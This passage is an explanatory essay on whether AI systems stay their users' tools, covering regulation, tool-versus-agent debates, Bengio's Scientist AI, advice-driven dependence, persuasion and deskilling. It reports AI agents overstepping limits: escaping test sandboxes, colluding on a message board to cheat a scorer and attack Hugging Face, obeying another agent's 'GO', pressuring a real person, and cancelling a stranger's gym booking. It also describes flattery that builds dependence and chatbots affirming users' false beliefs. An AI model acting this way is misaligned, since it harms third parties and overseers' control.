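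Companies might also shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that this kind of influence usually works slowly and in private, while the public is watching the AI debate closely. UA.News reports both views and notes that Amodei leaves a regulator to decide which companies the rules would cover. That decision could determine whether small developers survive.

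Limiting AI could mean forgoing very large benefits. Aguirre argues that specialised tools would provide nearly everything people want from superintelligence, but grants that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He adds that people can always build more powerful machines later, when they know how to do it safely, and that almost everyone will still benefit. But someone with a fatal illness now may die before then. His case for waiting therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is, because a small risk might not justify letting people die when a better machine could save them.

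The limits would also take an option away from people who want to merge with machines. They wouldn't affect an implant like Arbaugh's, which needs no superintelligence, but they would rule out the integration Chalmers preferred, in which people become the peers of superintelligent machines, because building those machines would be banned. Defenders of limits can answer that augmentation affects other people, since in the table one person's decision to delegate cuts the other's score from 3 to 1. That isn't enough to justify a ban, because a rival who works longer hours also takes clients from the architect. The danger of an uncontrollable machine is a much better reason, but it supports restricting the machine more than restricting what people do to their own brains.

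### Whether the path of technology is open to choice

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that this automation is inevitable and limits can only delay it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

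Barnett and colleagues point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Separate societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish met the Aztecs after more than 10,000 years of separation, both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, currency and professional armies. The researchers conclude that physical constraints and economic incentives, rather than human choices, largely determine which technologies people develop.

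This is good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one inventor, but much weaker evidence about what people then do with it. Britain and the United States have the same firearms but very different laws on who may carry them, and laws about use matter a great deal to the architect.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have held some technologies back. They attribute the limits on nuclear power to the availability of coal, gas and other substitutes. They argue that the real test is whether societies can restrain a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage nothing else can provide. Restraint has a poor record in such cases. Catholic monarchies failed to contain the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years. They accept human cloning as an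 exception, but note that a clone would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

Most of their failures involved things that people could easily copy or smuggle. A factory for advanced chips is much harder to hide than a book or a machine's design. But a trained AI model is software, and once it leaks it can spread as encryption did. Limits on AI would therefore have to work mainly before training, which is where Aguirre applies them.

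The history of nuclear weapons complicates both sides' arguments. Several countries built them despite international opposition, as Barnett and colleagues stress. But only nine have them today, far fewer than could have built them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Inspections and controls on uranium helped limit their spread, as did American and Soviet protection of allies. But the leading powers never gave theirs up, so this history is better evidence that a technology's spread can be limited than that the strongest states can be persuaded to do without it.

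Aguirre gives his own example: no army has bred genetically engineered soldiers, though this is probably possible. He says armies chose not to, and admits that attempts to stop major powers from getting a technology they badly want have mostly gone poorly. But engineered soldiers would take as long to grow up as clones, so Barnett and colleagues could explain this case the same way. None of these examples shows leading powers forgoing a technology that promised a quick and decisive advantage, as Aguirre asks the United States and China to do.

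Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. A forty-year delay could protect most of a working life for someone alive today and would give researchers time to learn how to control more powerful machines. Barnett and colleagues reply that people should want automation sooner because it could bring cures and abundance. *Water Above the Ocean*, a response by a writer who shares much of their determinism, objects that they offer no evidence that a highly automated world would turn out well.

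Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, rejects their determinism more directly. He argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can steer technology by developing some kinds before others. Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. For example, if racing alone has a payoff of only 2, two states that trust each other will both hold back, but if each is convinced that the other will build the machine anyway, both will build it.

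## Do the machines remain tools?

Whatever limits societies agree on, people will keep using the machines those limits allow. The tool argument assumes that these machines remain their users' tools. But a machine might take steps its user never asked for, or serve the company that runs it instead.

### Tools that report and agents that act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces his argument. His example was Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes. It scores the possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. If he doesn't like that route, he can ignore it or change the settings. The program has no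 goal that it could advance by tricking him.

In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given their data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what the action would lead to and which other actions scored well, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can write the program either way as long as they can separate the calculation from what follows it.

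Karnofsky expected the most advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because nearly all existing software could. Some objected that people would build agents to overtake their rivals. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This remedy is closer to Aguirre's legal limits than to a claim that tools will outcompete agents without intervention.

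One reader of the post imagined a tool that works out how to bring about world peace and then displays "press Enter for achieving peace". If the user can't judge the plan, the tool differs from an agent only in needing the user to press a key.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that agents would displace tools, partly because they are faster. Suppose a person's checking takes up a share *h* of the time a job needs, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster. The whole job then becomes 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster, up to a limit of 1/*h*. If the architect spends two hours checking a drawing that took her program two hours to make, *h* is one half, and even an instantaneous program would only double her output. A rival who skips the checking doesn't face this limit. Customers also tend to want results more than advice. People use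 Google Maps to get somewhere, and many would rather not drive at all.

Gwern also argued that agents learn better than tools because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can also refrain from acting, so it should be able to do anything a tool can. This assumes the agent has learned when to refrain, but events in 2026 put that in doubt.

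For some years it was hard to say whether those who predicted tools or those who predicted agents were right. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one commenter thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because chatbots could do far more than the tool camp had expected but hardly acted by themselves. Another was sure that companies were moving toward agents, and promised to admit a serious mistake if the best systems still couldn't carry out long series of actions without people in five years.

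By 2026, machines could act by themselves. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a shift from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that receive a goal and work out how to reach it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company deploys agents that can work together on a task, and private individuals now use agents for errands as small as booking a gym class. Gwern's economic prediction has held up well, and tools are no longer the obvious default. Karnofsky's narrower claim, that a machine can be very capable without acting by itself, has held up better, since the chatbots of 2023 fit that description.

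Gwern's claim about learning is harder to judge. A model still gets much of its knowledge from training to predict text, which doesn't require it to choose actions in the world. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

### Machines that went beyond their tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In each test, an agent had to break into a particular program and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without access to the internet. Instead they got online and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

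Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, agents had found a way to work out the secret codes without doing the tasks.

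They carried on for days because they assumed, in their written reasoning, that an automatic scorer would reject codes obtained this way. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. But the scorer checked only whether the code was right, so the break-in did not improve their results.

One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it noted that its task didn't cover outside companies, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although no person had given the order. Some other agents refused to take part, and a few described the attack as unethical.

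OpenAI traces some of this to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts, and the training reinforced the habit. So the kind of learning that Gwern expected to make agents more capable may also have made this model more likely to overstep.

Lu and Bengio describe similar cases elsewhere. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models gained access to three real organisations during security exercises. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a real person to accept harmful code into a public software project.

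Most customers couldn't run tests like these themselves, so they depend on the company to look for such faults and to give up revenue if fixing them delays a product.

Lu and Bengio retell a much smaller case, the closest to ordinary life, from Australian news reports. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his personal agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system would let it cancel other people's reservations, and it removed the person at the front of the queue, which moved the man up to third. He immediately told the agent to reverse this, but it couldn't. He had only asked a question, and a tool in Karnofsky's sense would have answered it and left the decision to him.

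### How far the incidents count against ordinary use

None of these cases shows that ordinary use is beyond control. OpenAI reduced the safeguards in its July tests to measure what the models could do, and it never intended to release the research model behind most of the activity. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate at which a model attacked surrounding systems in these tests by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the guardrails in the company's products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

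Those are the company's own findings, and the METR investigation didn't cover the safeguards. OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reaching the internet, but the investigation that uncovered the attack didn't begin until 19 July.

It's also hard to tell from a handful of incidents how often agents overstep, because nobody reports the errands that go well. The harm at the gym was small, and a booking system that checked who owned each reservation would have prevented it. That is the kind of external limit Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But the isolated computers in OpenAI's tests were also an external limit, and the agents got out of them. Such limits work only as long as a system can't find flaws their builders missed, and a superintelligence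 would presumably be much better at finding them.

Some people think developers can't produce obedient tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to solve harder problems. The July tests partly fit this. They included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. But the newer Claude model stopped when it recognised a real target, which suggests that persistence and restraint can improve together.

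For now, a careful user can keep an agent from doing anything she can't undo. The architect might let an agent draft her planning application but send it herself. This keeps the agent close to what Karnofsky meant by a tool, but it brings back the delay that Gwern thought would cost her business.

### A machine that predicts without pursuing goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks developers should build a different kind of machine, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls a Scientist AI. One part forms theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely, and it could also check actions an agent proposes. It would be a tool much like the one Karnofsky described, but Bengio doesn't expect it to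 appear by default.

He relies on two features of the training to keep the system a tool. First, when someone makes a claim, such as a company stating that its product is safe, the training data record that they said it and leave open whether it's true. The system should therefore learn to explain people's claims and wishes without adopting them. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A chatbot trained on people's ratings is rewarded for pleasing them, but this predictor would not be rewarded for changing anyone's mind.

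Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a mathematical argument. Training pushes the probability the predictor gives to a statement in a given context towards the one an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from the same assumptions and updating on the same data. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a predictor would have to understate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training favours them. They prove that, if their assumptions hold, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

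A separate layer checks each answer before releasing it. It divides the predicted odds of a specified harm if the system answers by the odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer when the logarithm of that ratio exceeds a set limit. For example, if answering would raise the odds of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the ratio is 10. An operator who tolerated a ratio of 5 would block that answer, and one who tolerated 20 would allow it.

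Bengio and colleagues have specified what must happen in the stage that separates claims from facts, but they have not completed an algorithm for it. The guarantee they proved doesn't cover mistakes caused by inadequate data, so the predictor won't warn of a hazard that its data don't reveal. People could also misuse the predictor or build it into an agent.

A commenter in the 2023 discussion raised an older objection, that a plan clever enough to reshape the world is dangerous whether a machine or a person carries it out. Bengio's predictor would help somewhat if the user thought to ask how the plan would affect other people, since its training should not lead it to hide the answer.

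### Whether buyers would accept the cost

If people used a Scientist AI only to answer questions, they would still have to read the answers and act on them, so an agent would be faster. A Scientist AI would be much more competitive as a check on agents. It would do most of the checking, and people would see only the actions it referred to them. A buyer would keep most of the agent's speed and pay for the extra computing.

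Whether buyers would pay depends partly on who suffers from an agent's mistakes. At the gym, a stranger lost her place in the queue and the agent's owner moved up. He regretted it, but a less scrupulous customer might not pay extra to prevent it unless the law made him liable. A hospital or bank that would bear the cost of its agent's mistakes has much more reason to pay. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to continue.

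The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's customers already use models with safeguards around them, and evidently put up with the inconvenience. But OpenAI itself went without many of those safeguards during tests in July. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on those tests. Afterwards the company paused some of its training, at what it calls significant cost.

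Since Bengio's design is unfinished, nobody knows what it would cost or how much capability a buyer would give up. If the loss is small, liability rules might persuade most firms to accept it. If it is large, firms that accept it would lose work to those that don't, and probably only a rule binding all firms would help.

### Whose tool it is

A machine that never exceeded its instructions might still serve someone other than its user. The company that supplies it decides how to train it, what to charge and when to change it. The company usually does well by giving customers what they want, but its interests can differ from theirs. If the architect asks her assistant whether a rival's cheaper program would suit her better, or whether she needs one at all, an honest answer might lose the company a customer.

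If the company kept whichever version of the assistant lost the fewest subscribers, it might end up with one that always mentioned the rival's faults first, even if nobody had programmed it to lie. The architect would find this hard to detect because she sees only her own conversations. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects assistants to replace search engines and social media feeds as the main way companies persuade their users and make money from them.

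His remedy is the legal duty to put users first, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. It would rule out secret payments to steer the architect, and it could also bar the company from training the assistant to favour the company's products. The company might also have to tell her about any conflict of interest it couldn't avoid, and she could sue if it broke the duty.

A user might have trouble proving that her assistant is biased. A lawyer who betrays a client may leave letters and payments behind, but bias in a trained model might show up only as a slight tendency across thousands of answers. A regulator could ask an assistant to compare two products, then swap the makers' names and repeat the question to see whether the recommendation changed. This would catch crude favouritism, but it would be much less useful for advice about a career or a marriage, where the regulator couldn't say what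 an unbiased answer would be.

A duty of loyalty also needs limits, since the gym agent was in a sense loyal to its owner and a stranger suffered for it. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the assistant owes its user what she asks for or what is good for her. If it only does as she asks, it may help her make a bad mistake, but if it overrules her for her own good, it has become her guardian. Lawyers usually explain the risks and then follow the client's decision, and the law could require the same of an assistant.

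On Pettit's view, the duty would make the architect freer, because the company would have to answer to a court for how it used its power over her. But the duty wouldn't stop the company from raising its price or withdrawing the assistant.

### Systems that users run themselves

The architect could avoid the company by running an openly released model on her own computer. Nobody could then change it without her consent, read her questions or close her account. She would still be using a model that other people had trained, with whatever bias the training left in it, but independent researchers could look for that bias in their own copies.

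*Keep the Future Human* gives two reasons to doubt open models. Anyone who has a copy of a model can generally remove its safety measures. Free operating systems also haven't ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google, so open models may not do much to spread power either. The second point matters less to one person than to society, because the architect needs only one adequate open model, however few other people use it.

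The July incident suggests that running a model at home would create a more serious problem for her, because much of what restrains OpenAI's models in its products lies outside the models, in the software, instructions and monitoring around them. She would have to supply these herself. OpenAI expects open models to reach capabilities comparable to those in the July incident soon, so running one at home would reduce her exposure to the company but increase the risk from the machine itself. A superintelligence might also need far more computing power than any individual could afford.

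A shared provider could reduce both risks. Aguirre suggests public development, or non-profit developers like Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. An association of architects could run an open model for its members, pay experts to monitor it and let members vote on changes. The association would be a doorkeeper too, but its members could replace its leaders. If its model lagged behind the best commercial ones, the members would have to decide how much work they were willing to lose to keep an assistant they controlled.

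## Does a person who takes a machine's advice stay in charge?

Even an assistant that the architect controls completely could weaken her own judgment. Suppose it only recommends a contractor, a type of roof or a reply to an angry client, and she decides whether to follow the advice. For the tool argument to hold, she must also be able to tell good advice from bad and keep forming her own view of what she wants.

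Reliance, the share of a person's decisions that follow a machine's advice, doesn't by itself show whether that person is in charge. A patient who follows her doctor's advice nine times out of ten may have weighed it carefully each time. Her autonomy is in doubt if she follows it because she has stopped weighing it, or no longer knows how.

### How reliance builds up

When a machine can only give advice, nothing happens until a person acts on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that the freedom to ignore advice protects people in a single exchange but may not over a long relationship. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows the route turn by turn and couldn't work it out alone. She still chooses her destinations and is free to take another road, but she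 has lost the habit of overruling the machine.

Oberman's model tracks a person's reliance, *e*, from one round of advice to the next:

*e*(next) = (1 − *d*)*e* + *n*(1 − *e*)

In each round, a share *d* of the person's existing reliance fades, and using the machine turns a share *n* of her remaining independence into reliance. Her reliance therefore grows quickly at first and then more slowly.

Suppose, for illustration, that *n* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.02. These values don't come from measurements of real users. Starting from zero, her reliance is 5% after one round and just under 10% after two. It reaches about 37% after 10 rounds and 63% after 30, and levels off at 71%, which is *n* ÷ (*n* + *d*). If nothing more adds to her reliance after that, it takes about 34 rounds to halve, more than three times as long as the roughly 10 rounds it took to get halfway to the ceiling.

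The ceiling depends on both numbers. If she practised without the machine often enough to raise *d* to 0.05, her reliance would level off at 50%. If she raised *d* to 0.2, it would level off at 20%.

In Oberman's model, a driver either follows the recommended turn or drives the route she already had in mind. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own. A driver might infer from an odd detour that there is traffic ahead and take a third road the assistant never mentioned. It would be strange to call this a loss of control, since the advice gave her more to think with. Oberman acknowledges that his upper limits overstate the loss for someone like her, and he leaves open whether her loss rises steadily as she relies more on the assistant. He also leaves out any change in what the person wants, so his model could fail to capture the danger to someone whose aims are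 shifting.

### An adviser that gains from reliance

Oberman also works out the best policy for an adviser rewarded only by its user's approval. In each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent, for instance by flattering her. The less helpful answer earns less approval now, but Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser second-guess it less and rate it more highly, so that answer earns more later.

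In his numerical example, a message that builds dependence loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval. Sent at the start, it raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts for 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the gains from the 14 later rounds add up to about 0.097, just under the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds, they add up to about 0.102. The adviser therefore gets the most approval by always giving its most helpful answer in sessions of up to 15 rounds, but does better in a session of 16 by starting with flattery.

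The number 16 is specific to the example, but the reasoning applies more widely. An assistant could behave well in every short test and still be rewarded for building dependence in someone who talks to it for years. Testers who looked only for bad advice could miss this, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the user would have done anyway.

Oberman thinks the problem remains even if the adviser is kind. He measures a person's power by what she could still secure no matter what the machine told her to do, his mathematical version of Pettit's idea of freedom. In his simplest example, someone whose reliance is 71% can count on getting her way in only 29% of rounds, because an adviser that treats her well today could turn against her.

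This measure assumes she would keep following advice at the same rate however bad it became. Real drivers would stop trusting an assistant that sent them into a lake, but they might not notice one that added five minutes to every journey. The measure is therefore more convincing for small or hidden harms than for obvious ones.

### What people hand over in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by four authors, two of them from Anthropic, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. It examined whether the machine might distort a user's picture of reality, her judgment of what matters, or her actions.

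The researchers illustrate all three with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. Or she might know it is a forest, but be pressured by the assistant into ranking jobs above nature when she doesn't hold that view. Or she might know what she thinks, ask the assistant to write her comment to the council, and send one that misrepresents her views.

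The real conversations were often more personal. Some users described plots against them, and Claude agreed that the plots were real. Others asked whether their partner was abusive and accepted Claude's judgment, or had Claude write every message in a courtship and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than 0.01% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential varied by subject, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software. By this evidence, the architect takes a bigger risk asking whether to leave her business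 partner than asking for help with a spreadsheet.

These figures measure the potential for distortion, not proven harm. The researchers compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her illness. He could lead her badly astray, but most doctors don't do this. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation and usually couldn't tell what the user valued or did next. Someone who sends a breakup message exactly as Claude wrote it may do so because it matches what she wants to say.

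They found signs of actual distortion in far fewer conversations. In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that seemed to go against their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later wrote that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who act on bad advice don't always return to say so. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted values, but that isn't very reassuring, because a person who didn't notice that her values had changed wouldn't complain about it.

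In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of approving ratings than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that dependence and approval go together, but doesn't test it, because people choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

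The ratings also differed according to whether people noticed what had happened. Users rated conversations better than average when they had apparently come to believe something false, but much worse when they had acted against their values. People can mark an assistant down only for what they notice, so their approval is a poor guide to whether they have kept their judgment.

An assistant trained on approval does not necessarily become steadily more harmful in this way. The researchers designed 360 prompts to draw out answers that would disempower the user, then scored the answers with the kind of model that companies use to train assistants. Choosing the highest-scoring answers changed the share of disempowering ones very little. That is a better result than Oberman's model suggests, but the scoring model also did little to discourage such answers.

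### Whether a machine can talk people round

Someone who thinks carefully about each piece of advice can still be at a disadvantage if the machine argues better than anyone she has met. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or machine trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

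The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points when they tried again.

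Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims, down from about 37, and it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

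These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion but don't refute it. The prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and changing one's mind about a policy isn't an example of that. In another experiment, which came closer to testing the prediction, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7. Giving away a few pence is still very different from signing a prescription that one believes to be wrong.

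When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, they also found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore leaves most people thinking much as they did before. But someone who consults an assistant every day might hear its arguments again before the effect of the last conversation has worn off, which the experiments didn't test. The experiments also used machines instructed to persuade, and participants who had volunteered. An assistant without such instructions would presumably be less persuasive, though the company that runs it could change its instructions.

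### Whether people lose the skills they hand over

A person's judgment can also weaken from disuse. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after.

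The 19 doctors were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. According to The Hospitalist, the decline was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, who had expected experienced doctors to be less affected.

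The doctors may have grown used to the machine doing some of the looking. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised experiment, so the patients or working conditions could have changed in ways the researchers didn't measure. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

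A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

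The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the machine. After they stopped using it, the rate was 36.3%, which was not significantly higher than at the start after adjusting for differences between the doctors. They apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the machine. But three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest decline. The two studies leave it uncertain whether experienced doctors lose skill by using AI.

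The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who get worse because they stop practising from novices who never become good. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the danger to novices in a randomised experiment. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution.

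Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower, a difference of about two letter grades, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster on average. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they had to fix the errors they ran into. The largest gap was in debugging, according to The Next Web, and debugging is the skill a programmer most needs to catch a machine's mistakes.

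The experiment covered one short lesson, so it can't show what happens over a career. It also used GPT-4o, an older chatbot, and programmers who use today's agents may leave even more of the work to the machine. But it suggests how a profession could lose its judgment without any of its members getting worse. The architect learned to assess a structure before AI could do it for her. If her trainees never learn, the firm will have no one who can check the machine's work after she retires.

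### Whether a lost skill is lost autonomy

Everyone lacks most of the skills their life depends on. Few people can grow their own food or repair a boiler, and hardly anyone would say that this prevents them from being autonomous. *Who's in Charge?* argues that someone who can no longer steer by the stars, but has satellite navigation, has lost a skill without losing power. On this view, a lost skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her, or to act on her values.

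Satellite navigation can even increase a driver's autonomy, if autonomy means being able to act on one's own aims. She still chooses where to go, and she can now visit cities she would once have been too nervous to drive in. Someone with a poor sense of direction gains the most.

Oberman's driver shows what this leaves out. Because she can't work out a route herself, she can't tell a sensible detour from one that sends her past a restaurant because the restaurant paid for it. If the service fails, she may not get home. On Pettit's view, the service has become her doorkeeper, even if it has never blocked any of her options. Choosing a route can also be part of choosing what to do with the day, and she might have preferred the coast road if she had known about it.

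Both sides are right about some skills, and navigation is an easy case for those who think losing the skill is harmless. The driver finds out within hours whether the system got her to the right place. She can switch to a rival app or ask a passer-by. Her destination is also quite separate from the route, so she can let the system choose the route and still decide for herself where to go.

A person who asks a machine whether to leave her job may not find out for years whether the advice was good, and she will never know how the other choice would have turned out. Working out what she wants is also most of the decision. If she loses the ability to do that, the machine can't make up for the loss, because she no longer has clear aims for it to serve.

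A lost skill is therefore lost autonomy when a person needed it to form her aims, or to catch mistakes that nothing else would reveal. The architect can safely forget how to calculate the load on a beam as long as an independent engineer still checks the figures. She can't safely forget what makes a building good, since that is what she needs in order to instruct anyone. The engineer's protection also disappears if all the engineers forget as well, so a loss that is harmless for one person may be dangerous for a whole society. (Whether human checking actually improves a machine's results is a matter for the section "Can a person, augmented or not, still add anything?")

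### Habits and designs that preserve judgment

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of everyone in their experiment and identified six ways of using the assistant. People who used it in three of these ways scored much better on the quiz.

| How programmers used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 24 minutes | 86% |
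| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Handed over the whole task | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started by themselves and gradually handed over the work | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

The programmers who did well still got a lot of help. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that they used the assistant to build their understanding as well as to produce code. They took only a few minutes longer than those who handed over everything, though an employer in a competitive firm might not accept a few extra minutes on every task.

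These results are promising but don't prove that the habits caused the learning. Only about 26 people used the assistant, so each group was tiny. They also chose their own way of working, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. A stronger study would assign people to different habits at random and test them again months later.

Regular practice without the machine may help, since in Oberman's model anything that makes reliance fade faster lowers its ceiling. The colonoscopy studies give this idea mixed support. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss when they went back to working entirely without AI. But after the Polish centres introduced AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, so their doctors were still getting some unaided practice when their detection rate fell. If AI did cause the decline, this practice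 wasn't enough to prevent it.

Designers can also change the assistant. The persuasion experiments give good evidence for making the AI slower and briefer, because the researchers randomly assigned people to that version and found that it lost its advantage over the coached debaters. However, people felt that they had learned less from it, and someone who wants a full answer to a medical question would not want a 50-word limit.

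Oberman considers two safeguards. A designer could cap how much influence the machine has over a person's decisions, or wipe its memory at intervals so that her reliance starts again from a low level. In his model, the cap limits how much control she can lose from then on, and frequent enough wiping removes the machine's incentive to build dependence. Neither safeguard undoes decisions the machine has already steered or restores skills that have decayed through disuse. His proofs apply only to the model, and real people keep their habits when a chatbot loses its memory. It also isn't clear how anyone would enforce a cap on how often a person takes advice.

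Another approach is to test whether assistants encourage people to think for themselves. HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated requests to measure six kinds of behaviour, including whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, encourages learning and leaves important decisions to the user. The assistants tested gave low to moderate support for users' agency overall, with large differences between companies. Such a benchmark could help a buyer choose an assistant, but it measures only how the assistant answers, and users might ignore any encouragement to think for themselves.

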